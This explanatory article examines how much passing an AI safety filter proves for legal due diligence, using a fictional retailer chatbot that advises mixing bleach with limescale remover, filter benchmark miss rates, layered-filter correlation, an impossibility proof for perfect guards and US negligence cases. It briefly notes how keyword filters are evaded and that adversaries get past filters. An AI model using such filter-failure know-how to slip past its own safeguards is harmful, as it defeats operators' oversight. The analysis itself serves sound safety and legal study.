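# When Passing an Automated Safety Filter Is Treated as Evidence of Due Diligence

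## What a safety filter does and what due diligence requires

A safety filter is software that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system or online platform and allows, blocks or flags each item. Due diligence is the steps a party takes, and can document, to find and reduce the risks it creates. When a harmful item gets past the filter and a customer sues or a regulator asks questions, the company may say that the filter was working and cleared the item, and offer this as evidence of due diligence. The strength of that evidence depends on what the filter checked and what the law required of the company.

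Suppose an online retailer of household goods answers customers through a support chatbot on its website. It rents the chatbot's model and a ready-made safety filter from a cloud vendor, and adds some instructions about orders and returns. The vendor is the provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. The retailer is the deployer, the company that uses the system in its own business. A customer asks whether the shop's limescale remover would work better with bleach, and the chatbot says yes. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and the customer ends up in hospital.

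The retailer is fictional. The filter settings described below are real ones, which OpenAI and Microsoft document for business customers.

### One message through the system

The customer's question goes first to an input check, where a model called a classifier scores how likely the text is to belong to a harmful category. The moderation service of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, plus an overall flag of true or false. A higher score means more confidence, but Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* relays a warning from earlier OpenAI documentation that developers should not read the scores as probabilities. Microsoft instead grades text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

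None of these categories covers bad advice about cleaning products, so the question would almost certainly score low in all of them and go through to the model. An output check then scores the model's answer, and a short, friendly sentence about limescale scores low too. The filter passes both, meaning it doesn't act on either. A pass shows only that no score crossed the threshold above which the filter acts.

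The deployer can usually change the threshold. For text, Microsoft sets it at medium by default, so anything graded low goes through. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm text is a message from someone who is having thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. If a customer typed that into the retailer's returns chat, the default filter would pass it. That may be the right setting, since blocking a plea for help could be worse, but someone at the retailer who saw only the word "passed" would not know what the customer had written. Microsoft's documentation also labels the "High" threshold the most restrictive, although it flags only the most severe content, so a deployer who goes by the label gets the loosest filter while believing it is the strictest.

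When a model's filter flags an item, Microsoft's customers can have the filter block it or only annotate it, which means recording the flag and letting the item through. OpenAI leaves any blocking to the developer's own software. The model generates its answer as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and to check them before showing the answer to anyone. If the retailer streams answers to the screen as the model writes them, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, when the shopper may already have read it. A check can also fail and return an error instead of scores, and what happens then depends on whether and how the retailer's code handles the error.

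Last, the system can write a log entry. Microsoft's annotations record the category, the severity and whether the filter blocked the item. Customers can keep annotations running with blocking turned off, so a log can accumulate flags that nobody acted on.

Some traffic is never filtered. Suppose the chatbot can also look up orders and issue refunds by sending requests to other software. Microsoft treats those requests and the replies to them as separate checkpoints, and scans them only if the customer has configured it to. An agent (a chatbot that can act in this way) also has its own filter settings, which fully override the model's, so strict settings on the model don't protect an agent whose own settings are lax.

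### Keyword lists, hash matching and classifiers

Classifiers are one of three common techniques, and a pass means something different under each.

A keyword list blocks text that contains a forbidden term, so a pass means that no listed term appeared. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reviewed filters against sexual abuse imagery and found that keyword lists are rigid, cannot take several cues into account, and mishandle words that have an innocent meaning. It also found that people evade them by inserting extra characters or by trying phrases until one works. Keyword lists do catch things that classifiers miss. An error message posted on Microsoft's developer forum shows a custom Chinese-language list blocking a prompt that the hate and self-harm classifiers had graded safe. Our retailer could put "bleach" on a list, but that would turn away everyone who wants to buy some.

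Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those in a database of known illegal files. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, distinguishes two types. Cryptographic hashing finds only exact copies, because the slightest change to a file produces a completely different hash. Perceptual hashing also finds near copies, such as an image that has been compressed or brightened. It compares the images themselves rather than the objects they show, so two very different photographs of the same object will not match. Passing a cryptographic check means only that the file is not an exact copy of anything in the database, so a known image with a single altered pixel gets through. Passing a perceptual check means that the software found no close match in the database, and NIST notes that it can miss one. If a retailer's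 customers upload photographs of damaged goods, hash matching can detect a copy of a known abuse image but not a newly made one.

A trained classifier can recognise material that nobody has catalogued, but a pass means only that the item scored below the threshold in the categories the classifier covers, and that score may be wrong. NIST states that no practical classifier will have zero error. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for the four categories in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others, so a pass may be less reliable for Polish text than for German. OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so an image sent without text scores 0 in it whatever the picture shows. A separate field in the response lists the kinds of input each score applies to. If a company stores the scores without that field, those zeros will later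 look like clean results.

### Three claims that go by the name of "passed"

After the accident, the retailer's lawyer writes that the chatbot "passed its safety checks". This could mean that the filter allowed this question and answer, that the chatbot had a filter, or that the filter had done well in a test. People easily confuse these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

The log settles whether the item passed. Here it did, and the customer was poisoned all the same.

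A system can have a filter that annotates content without blocking it, is set to "High" by mistake, or never receives the refund requests. A court would need to know how the filter was configured on the evening in question to learn anything from the claim that the system had one.

The relevance of a test result depends on when the test was run, which version was tested and what material was used. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is dated June 2026, but its evaluations used datasets available in September 2024, and OpenAI notes that they do not cover more recent datasets or models. The text results range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment, on a measure where 1 would be perfect. There is no pass mark. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, and warns customers whose own rules rely on the model's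 scores that they may have to recalibrate. These results come from the vendor's tests of its own filter. Unless the retailer tested its own chatbot, quite possibly nobody has checked how it answers questions about bleach.

### Negligence and the standard of care

The injured customer's most likely claim is negligence. The customer would have to show that the retailer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is damage a court can compensate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of "ordinary care or skill". The standard of care is the level of precaution the law expects of a party in a given position. According to a primer by Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent certification of AI systems,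 courts set this standard by considering how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and how burdensome further precautions would have been.

The filter is mainly relevant to breach, and in this case it is weak evidence. A shop that sells both bleach and limescale remover can expect someone to ask about combining them, and the harm from doing so is serious. Instructing the chatbot never to advise on mixing chemicals would have taken a few minutes. In its defence, the retailer can show that it took care over hate speech, violence and self-harm, but those are different risks. Its defence is stronger if nobody in its place would have foreseen what caused the injury. It is also stronger on causation if the precaution that the customer's lawyers propose would not have prevented the answer.

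Due diligence is broader than any one safeguard. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compared four British and European regulatory regimes and found the same four stages of governance in all of them: identify the risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then improve the safeguards and correct what failed. A filter is one of the safeguards in the second stage. Its logs can also help with monitoring if someone reads them. The retailer in the example skipped identifying the risks, because it switched on a general-purpose filter without asking what its own customers might want to know.

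The vendor could not have done that part for the shop. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know where their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while the businesses that use the models know the use but not the likely failures. (Microsoft, which sells such filters, helped fund the research.) A pass from a vendor's filter has the same weakness, because the vendor chose the categories without knowing the shop and the shop relied on them without knowing their limits.

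### From evidence to immunity

The discussion so far has treated the filter as ordinary evidence of care, which a judge or jury weighs along with everything else. Legislators can give a precaution more weight than that. Three versions of a California bill, SB 813, each gave a different weight to certification and audit of AI systems by outside bodies, and the same choices arise for a filter.

In March 2025 the bill offered an affirmative defence to companies that could prove their AI system was certified at the time of the injury. The defence would defeat a claim even if the injured person proved all four elements of negligence. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct. Analysts for the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield" and objected that immunity takes away the reason to be careful.

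A later draft, preserved in the legislative history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law draws from a proven fact unless the other side disproves it. If a developer had a certificate, a court would have presumed that it had exercised reasonable care. Claimants in negligence already have to prove carelessness, so the draft would have changed ordinary law in degree, by requiring them to overcome the certificate as well.

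Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version in September 2026, along with a companion bill that, CIO Dive reported, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Under the signed version, an audit that follows a recognised standard is again only evidence, "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that even this would make companies feel obliged to buy supposedly voluntary audits as a defensive measure. The enacted text partly answers that objection by ruling out liability based solely on failure to follow such a standard.

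A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a party which has taken specified steps. The March 2025 draft would have created one through the affirmative defence. This appeals to companies because they would have to show only that they took the listed precautions, not that those precautions were good enough. A legislature can withdraw this protection. Colorado's 2024 AI act combined a duty of reasonable care with affirmative defences, but the state replaced the act before it took effect. The new law applies from January 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It contains neither the duty nor the defences, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes, and leaves discrimination by AI systems to existing anti-discrimination law.

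### Duties of care and duties of result

Everything above assumes a duty to take care, under which a company that acted reasonably is not liable even if someone got hurt. Other duties concern the result, however careful the company was. Fathom gives the example of mass-produced physical goods, such as a toy with an obvious choking hazard, which courts often hold to a stricter standard than negligence. If the limescale remover had leaked through a badly made cap, the manufacturer's excellent quality control would generally not be a defense. A company can also take on a duty of result by promising in a contract that a certain thing will not happen.

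A filter can help directly only with a duty of care. Under a duty of result, it makes the bad outcome rarer, but proof that it was running does not excuse the outcome once it has occurred. A filter's legal value therefore depends largely on whether a court treats a chatbot as a service or as a product, which is unsettled. Many courts have applied negligence to apps and algorithms, and one has let a negligence claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

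### Five routes to legal weight

A filter pass can acquire legal weight in five ways:

- In court, a company offers the filter and its records as evidence that it met the standard of care.
- Under a statute, screening can be a recognised way to comply: the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* describes Ofcom's codes as recommending measures that online services can take to meet their duties, and one such measure, which Ofcom adopted in Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), is hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, a technology that Ofcom's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services* would have providers not merely install but use "effectively".
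- For market approval, a provider can cite its filter in a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that a product meets legal requirements.
- By contract, a filter can be the price of protection: under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, business customers who generate text or code keep Microsoft's promise to defend them against certain intellectual property claims only if they have switched on named filters, tested their own product and kept the report.
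- Through an audit, an outside examiner reviews the filter along with other controls, and the company shows the resulting report to customers, regulators or a court.

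## How much a filter pass proves

How much a pass proves depends on three rates: how often the system produces harmful output, how often the filter misses it, and how often the filter blocks harmless output. With all three, the retailer can work out how likely a cleared answer is to be harmful.

### A month of outputs

Suppose the retailer's chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs a month, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The filter misses 10% of the harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

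| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Blocked | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter passes 989,110 outputs, and 100 of them are harmful, or about 1 in 9,900. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the same answer. It divides the probability that an output is harmful and passes by the probability that an output passes at all:

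P(harmful | pass) = (0.10 × 0.001) / (0.10 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0001

A pass lowers the chance that an output is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The size of that drop depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful outputs that pass divided by the share of harmless outputs that pass. Here those shares are 10% and 99%, so the ratio is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.10. A pass is stronger evidence that an output is harmless the closer the ratio is to 0, and it is no evidence if the ratio is 1.

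The retailer's lawyer could truthfully write that 99.99% of the answers the filter cleared were harmless, but 99.9% of all the answers were harmless before filtering. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Because so few outputs are harmful, a filter that passed everything would give the right verdict on 99.9% of them, while this filter does so on 99.0%.

The 90% is also an average over different kinds of harm. Dangerous cleaning advice falls outside the filter's categories, so for that harm the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

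These figures are relevant to whether the retailer's precautions as a whole were reasonable. They don't help in judging the answer that put the customer in hospital, since everyone now knows it was harmful.

### Conversations that are already risky

Suppose 20% of outputs are harmful in conversations that the retailer already knows to be risky, for instance because the customer has written about wanting to hurt someone. Out of 1,000 such outputs, the filter passes 20 of the 200 harmful ones and 792 of the 800 harmless ones. So 20 of the 812 outputs it passes are harmful, which is about 2.5%, or 1 in 41.

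In both cases a pass divides the odds of harm by about ten, but here the odds start at 1 to 4 and end at about 1 to 40, or roughly 2.5%. A cleared output in a risky conversation is roughly 240 times as likely to be harmful as a cleared output in general, although the log entry is the same. A company that quotes its overall figure to defend what happened in one of these conversations is using the wrong number. Even 2.5% may be too low, because it is correct only if the filter works as well on difficult conversations as on ordinary ones.

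### What the threshold trades off

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff for a filter built by their employer, the AI developer Reflection, and for seven other models. Their filter caught 93.2% of harmful responses when allowed to flag 5% of safe ones, and 97.5% when allowed to flag 10%.

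If those rates held for the retailer, the first setting would miss 68 harmful answers a month and block about 50,000 harmless ones. The second would miss 25 and block about 100,000. Stopping 43 more harmful answers would leave about 50,000 more ordinary customers without a reply. Either setting might be reasonable, depending on how bad the harm is, but a court could not judge the choice from the catch rate alone.

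Some filters are much more sensitive to the setting. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model that Ovalle and colleagues instructed to act as a filter, caught 87.3% of harmful requests at the 10% limit but only 46.6% at the 5% limit. Scores from models like this one bunch near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to remove the last few false alarms also loses many correct catches. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to treat the default threshold as a starting point and choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations.

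A low miss rate doesn't guarantee that a pass is strong evidence. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated filters on the same items, about half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. Two of the general-purpose models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, missed almost the same share of harmful items, 7.5% and 7.7%. But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and Llama flagged 85%. By these figures, a pass from Gemma cuts the odds of harm about tenfold, while a pass from Llama only halves them, because Llama rarely passes harmless items either. A third model, OLMo-2-7B, flagged just 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones.

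### Adding a second filter

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful outputs, which comes to 100 a month, and the operator runs a second filter with the same miss rate behind it. The second filter catches 90 of those 100 if its errors are independent of the first's, but none if it misses exactly the same outputs.

The cases in between follow from a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to layered AI safeguards. For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂ that check the same items, the share that both miss is

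p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With both miss rates at 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 37 of the month's 1,000 harmful outputs, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 55. The second filter is still worth having in both cases, but a company that multiplied the two miss rates together would report 10.

A second filter would also block more harmless outputs. If it too wrongly flags 1% of them, and its errors are independent of the first filter's, the number blocked each month rises from 9,990 to about 19,900.

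Layering of this kind is standard practice in safety engineering, where it is called defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. But the evidence on software gives little reason to assume that layers fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that different people had written to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Later researchers found the same pattern in code written by AI models, where a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

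Language models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would give one third. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. These were general knowledge questions, so the 60% figure doesn't carry over to filters. But because errors can overlap, a company that claims two filters are safer than one should have run both on the same harmful items and counted how many got past both. A second filter with the same list of categories would have made no difference to the bleach answer.

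### How little a clean test shows

Suppose that before launch, the retailer has staff read 1,000 representative outputs that the filter passed, and they find nothing harmful. This suggests that the failure rate is low, but it may not be zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of trials when none of them fail.

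For a chatbot that writes a million outputs a month, 0.3% is 3,000 harmful outputs, but the retailer's chatbot produces only 1,000 a month with no filter. The unfiltered chatbot would have a 37% chance of getting through the same test without a failure, compared with 90% for the filtered one. The clean result therefore does little to show that the filter is working. To support a claim that no more than 1 in 10,000 cleared outputs is harmful, staff would have to read about 30,000 of them and find none that are harmful.

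Testing the filter on examples already labelled as harmful takes less work. If it caught 1,000 out of 1,000, its miss rate would be below about 0.3%, or at most about 3 misses a month for the retailer. But this holds only for harms that resemble the examples. The examples also have to be separate cases, because a thousand rewordings of ten questions provide little more evidence than the ten questions alone. The test has to be repeated whenever the vendor updates the filter.

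The same limit applies to false alarms. In *BELLS-O*, an independent comparison of filters (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), several products raised no false alarms on 300 harmless items. The paper uses a slightly more cautious formula than the one above and reports that the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At the retailer's volume, that would be 13,000 blocked answers a month.

### Measured performance in 2025 and 2026

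Real filters range from much better than the retailer's to almost useless, and the same filter can be either, depending on the test. The table covers filters that check a model's responses. It compares two of the tests already mentioned with a third, from *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Ovalle and colleagues set each threshold to flag at most 10% of safe items, so their column shows only the miss rate.

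| Filter | Waibl and colleagues: missed / false alarms | Ovalle and colleagues: missed | Zhao and colleagues: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 4.2% / 0.0% | 21.9% | 97% / 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 5.7% / 0.3% | not tested | 76% / 17% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 9.8% / 0.0% | 32.6% | 56% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 17.7% / 2.7% | not tested | 97% / 13% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30.1% / 0.7% | not tested | 99% / 0% |

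Differences between the test sets explain much of the spread in results. Waibl and colleagues used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless request-response pairs, all machine-written and meant to be clear-cut. The samples they print are in English. Ovalle and colleagues used English conversations and included grey areas. Zhao and colleagues wrote their items in 13 language settings, took their safety rules from 17 regulatory sources, and deliberately made the responses borderline. Some of those rules concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which ordinary content filters weren't built to check, so a miss rate of 97% partly reflects a mismatch between the filter's rules and the test's. Zhao and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that can read a rule supplied with each item. Even with the relevant rule, it missed more than half of the harmful responses, though only 6% of the simplest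 harmful requests.

The miss rate also depends on the filter's settings. Qwen3Guard sorts items into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its miss rate is 4.2% if controversial items count as flagged, and rises to 11.2% on the same test if the deployer lets them through.

A vendor can therefore quote 96% in good faith, but that figure may be a poor guide to how the filter performs on a particular customer's traffic. An official pass mark would have the same problem unless its definition included the test set and settings.

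The retailer's invented 90% is close to what one developer reports. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware AI reports a miss rate of 9.5% and a false alarm rate of 4.3% for the smaller version of its filter, which checks users' requests, averaged over seven English test sets. Astroware then checked a sample of the apparent errors against its own written policy and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless items with the wrong label, such as a request for a joke about men. Correcting those labels lowers the miss rate to 3.1%. Astroware may well be right about the jokes, but because it judged its own filter by its own policy, an opposing expert would want to see the items.

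Safeguards can do worse in other languages by missing more harmful requests or by flagging more safe ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that the safeguards of AI models tend to be slightly weaker outside English, with differences between types of harm. On a multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard filter missed only 5.8% of harmful requests in Indian languages but flagged 68.5% of safe ones, compared with 16.2% of safe ones in a group of mostly European languages. A shop with Hindi-speaking customers would probably loosen such a filter or turn it off within a week, and the published miss rate would then no longer apply.

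Long conversations are harder to assess because many tests leave them out. Waibl and colleagues tested only single exchanges. Ovalle and colleagues tested longer conversations, scoring each turn with the earlier ones as context, and report that their filter's scores did not decline on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). HaloGuard's developers trained it on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, so a deployer has to cut longer ones short or feed them through in overlapping pieces. A pass on a shortened input covers only the part that the filter read. The AI model itself may also become less safe as a conversation goes on. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that strong safety on the first turn does not guarantee safety later.

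People who are determined to get past a filter do better than all of these figures suggest.

### Whether a perfect filter is possible

Engineers can reduce the miss rate, but *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for some rules, they cannot bring it to zero without blocking something harmless.

The model has three parts. A generator takes a prompt and some random choices and produces a finite string of symbols; it is "full" if it can produce every possible string. A policy is the set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that takes the prompt and the output and always finishes with a verdict of block or pass. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy. For example, a guard that blocks everything lets no forbidden output through.

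The main theorem is that a full generator has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether the policy forbids a given string. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard. To find out whether a string is forbidden, they can search through prompts and random choices until the generator produces that string, as a full generator eventually must, and then check the guard's verdict. This procedure decides the policy, so an undecidable policy has no exact guard.

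A policy against programs that would ever take a harmful action is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can apply it correctly to every program. For example, a program might run another program to its end and then delete a customer's files. It is harmful only if the other program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish. Every filter for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of corrections. A filter that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

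Amer and colleagues are careful about the limits of this result. Exact enforcement remains possible in several cases:

- A guard can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, because checking for them is mechanical.
- If outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite set, so an exact guard exists in principle, though there may be no practical way to build it.
- If every program that the system writes is sure to stop within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a guard can run it and see what it does.
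- A monitor that sees every action before it happens, and can stop it, can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions.

The last case is useful to the retailer. A rule against refunds above a fixed sum can be enforced without exception if every refund request goes through a checkpoint that can block it. A rule against harmful advice has no such checkpoint, because the harm depends on what the words mean and what the customer does with them.

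The theorem also doesn't show that filters make many mistakes in practice. It is about the number of possible strings that a guard gets wrong, and those strings may almost never come up. Amer and colleagues show that for any given pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and hardly ever blocks anything else, although no general method will find it. The retailer therefore can't excuse its 10% miss rate by saying that mathematicians have proved perfection impossible. Its chatbot has a length limit, so it isn't a full generator, and the theorem would not explain why the rate is 10% rather than 1%.

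The paper also makes an ethical argument, separate from its proof. It calls a general promise of perfect guardrails an "ethical failure of precision", and says it is a moral failure to use either that promise or the impossibility of keeping it to escape responsibility. It argues that even perfect enforcement leaves open whether the policy was the right one, and somebody chose the policy. Blocking more is not automatically safer, because it can withhold a warning that someone needs. If the retailer's filter refused every question about bleach, the customer would never read "do not mix these".

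This moral claim doesn't settle legal liability, but it leads to a practical recommendation. Amer and colleagues say that when no guard can enforce a policy exactly, the policy should state which errors it tolerates, at what rate and under what conditions of use, and who reviews the cases that go wrong. They add that the reviewers need enough information, time and authority to change or suspend the system, because merely approving each step is not oversight. The retailer could apply this to its own filter by deciding before launch whether 100 misses a month was acceptable and who would deal with them.

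## How courts weigh a filter in negligence and product liability cases

The retailer can decide before launch that 100 missed answers a month is acceptable, but if one of those answers injures a customer, a judge or jury may disagree. American courts have a well-known formula for judging whether a risk was reasonable, which comes from a case about a sunken barge.

### The Learned Hand test

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside it. Men from a tug carelessly adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines before moving another barge nearby. All six barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but it sank because its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

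In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge owner sought compensation for a sinking, and the other side blamed the barge's absent attendant. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that an owner's duty to guard against harm depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand thought it fair to require an attendant on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, where crews were constantly moving barges in a hurry. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

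Hand also held that tying up a barge properly does not always excuse the attendant's absence. Similarly, having a working filter may not be a sufficient defense for a company, because the injured customer's lawyers will ask about another precaution it left out.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the filter's misses causes an injury costing $100,000. At 100 misses a month, the expected harm is $100,000 a month. A human review step that costs $40,000 a month and halves the number of injuries would prevent $50,000 of that harm. Because the step costs less than the harm it prevents, the retailer should have it under Hand's test, even though it already has a filter.

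The harm the filter already prevents has no bearing on whether the retailer should also spend $40,000 to prevent another $50,000 of expected harm. The retailer might point out that without the filter there would be 1,000 harmful answers a month and, at the same injury rate, $1 million of expected harm, which is a good reason to run the filter.

A court has to compare the cost of the extra step with the harm it would prevent, which is less than all the harm that remains. If human review cost $60,000 and would prevent only $50,000 of the remaining $100,000 in expected harm, the retailer could reasonably refuse it.

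Cheap precautions can also weaken the case for expensive ones. An instruction never to advise on mixing chemicals costs almost nothing. If it prevented 60% of the injuries, $40,000 of expected harm would remain, and human review would then prevent only $20,000 of harm at a cost of $40,000. The customer's lawyers therefore have a stronger argument that the retailer should have added the instruction than that it should have hired reviewers. A retailer that had already taken the cheap precautions would have a better argument for not paying for human review.

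The burden of a precaution includes the trouble it causes other customers. Moving the filter that Ovalle and colleagues tested to its stricter setting would block 43 more harmful answers a month, but also about 50,000 more harmless ones. In this example, each missed harmful answer carries $1,000 of expected harm, so the change would prevent $43,000 of expected harm a month. It is worth making only if a wrongly blocked answer costs less than about 86 cents on average.

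The evidence in a real case would be less tidy than these sums. $40,000 is about four cents for each of the 989,110 answers that the filter passes each month, so the reviewers could read only a selection, such as answers that mention hazardous products. Experts would argue about whether that would halve the injuries. Hand himself used algebra only to bring the idea "into relief", and decided the case on the short January days and the wartime traffic, without assigning numbers to them.

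A retailer that measures its filter's miss rate gives the other side a figure for P, the probability of harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI developers liable, but warns that the prospect of liability can discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks. He therefore thinks lawsuits cannot replace regulation that requires developers to investigate risks.

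### Doing what everyone else does

The retailer may say that every shop with a chatbot uses a filter like its own and that none pays people to check the answers. Hand (1932) dealt with a similar defence in *The T. J. Hooper*, fifteen years before the *Anna C* case. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale. The tugs had no radio receivers, so they missed the weather warnings that should have sent them to shelter.

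Only some tugs carried radios at the time, and the owner argued unsuccessfully that going without one was normal in the industry. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, treat this as the starting point for how American courts handle industry standards of every kind. Hand still left room for custom in the *Anna C* case, where he did not decide whether an attendant had to be on board at night and suggested that the custom of the harbour might settle the question.

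The barge owners in *The T. J. Hooper* argued due diligence, because their contracts excused them if they had used reasonable means to make the barges seaworthy. Both barges had pumps, but the steam pump's tubes burst on one and loose coal clogged the suction on the other. Judge Learned Hand accepted that no diligence can find every weak seam in a hull, but reasoned that this is why barges have pumps. He called the owners' inspection of theirs "perfunctory". A retailer that installed a filter and never checked its settings would be in much the same position.

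The modern rule comes from the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law. H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* quotes it as saying that following custom is evidence that someone was not negligent "but does not preclude a finding of negligence". The main exception is medicine, where the profession's custom sets the standard. AI vendors would struggle to claim the same treatment because, as Hurwitz and Lu point out, it mostly applies to self-regulating professions, whose members can also face professional discipline.

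Hurwitz and Lu surveyed a fairly small set of reported technology cases and found that courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive. Compliance carried the most weight when the injured person could not point to a concrete alternative or other evidence of danger, and less when the standard did not address the risk that caused the injury. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to be weaker evidence than older ones, because industry custom is valuable when it reflects experience of accidents, and a young industry has little such experience.

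By this reasoning, evidence that other retailers use the same filter would show that the shop followed common practice. This evidence would help the shop more if those retailers had chosen the filter after years of chatbot accidents than if they had all recently accepted it as a default.

### Obeying a safety statute

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), someone who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute is designed to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Obeying a statute, however, is only evidence of care. Under a standard New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry customs or government rules "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive".

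Suppose a law requires chatbots to detect messages about suicide, and the retailer's filter does so. Obeying that law has very little bearing on whether the retailer took reasonable care to prevent bleach poisoning. If the retailer had ignored the law, the poisoned customer could not have used that violation to prove negligence either, because the law was meant to prevent a different kind of harm.

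A filter can matter more when a company has broken a statute. The American Law Institute lists reasonable care in trying to comply as one excuse for a violation. If a law forbade some type of output and the filter let one through, the company could support that excuse with evidence of how it chose, tested and monitored the filter, but not with the mere fact that the output passed.

States differ in how they treat compliance with safety regulations in product liability cases. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* describes the traditional view that compliance is relevant to whether a design is defective but does not settle the question. In late 2023, however, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court broadly declared evidence of compliance inadmissible in these cases. In the few states that take this approach, a jury might never hear that the company had followed the rules.

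### Walters v. OpenAI

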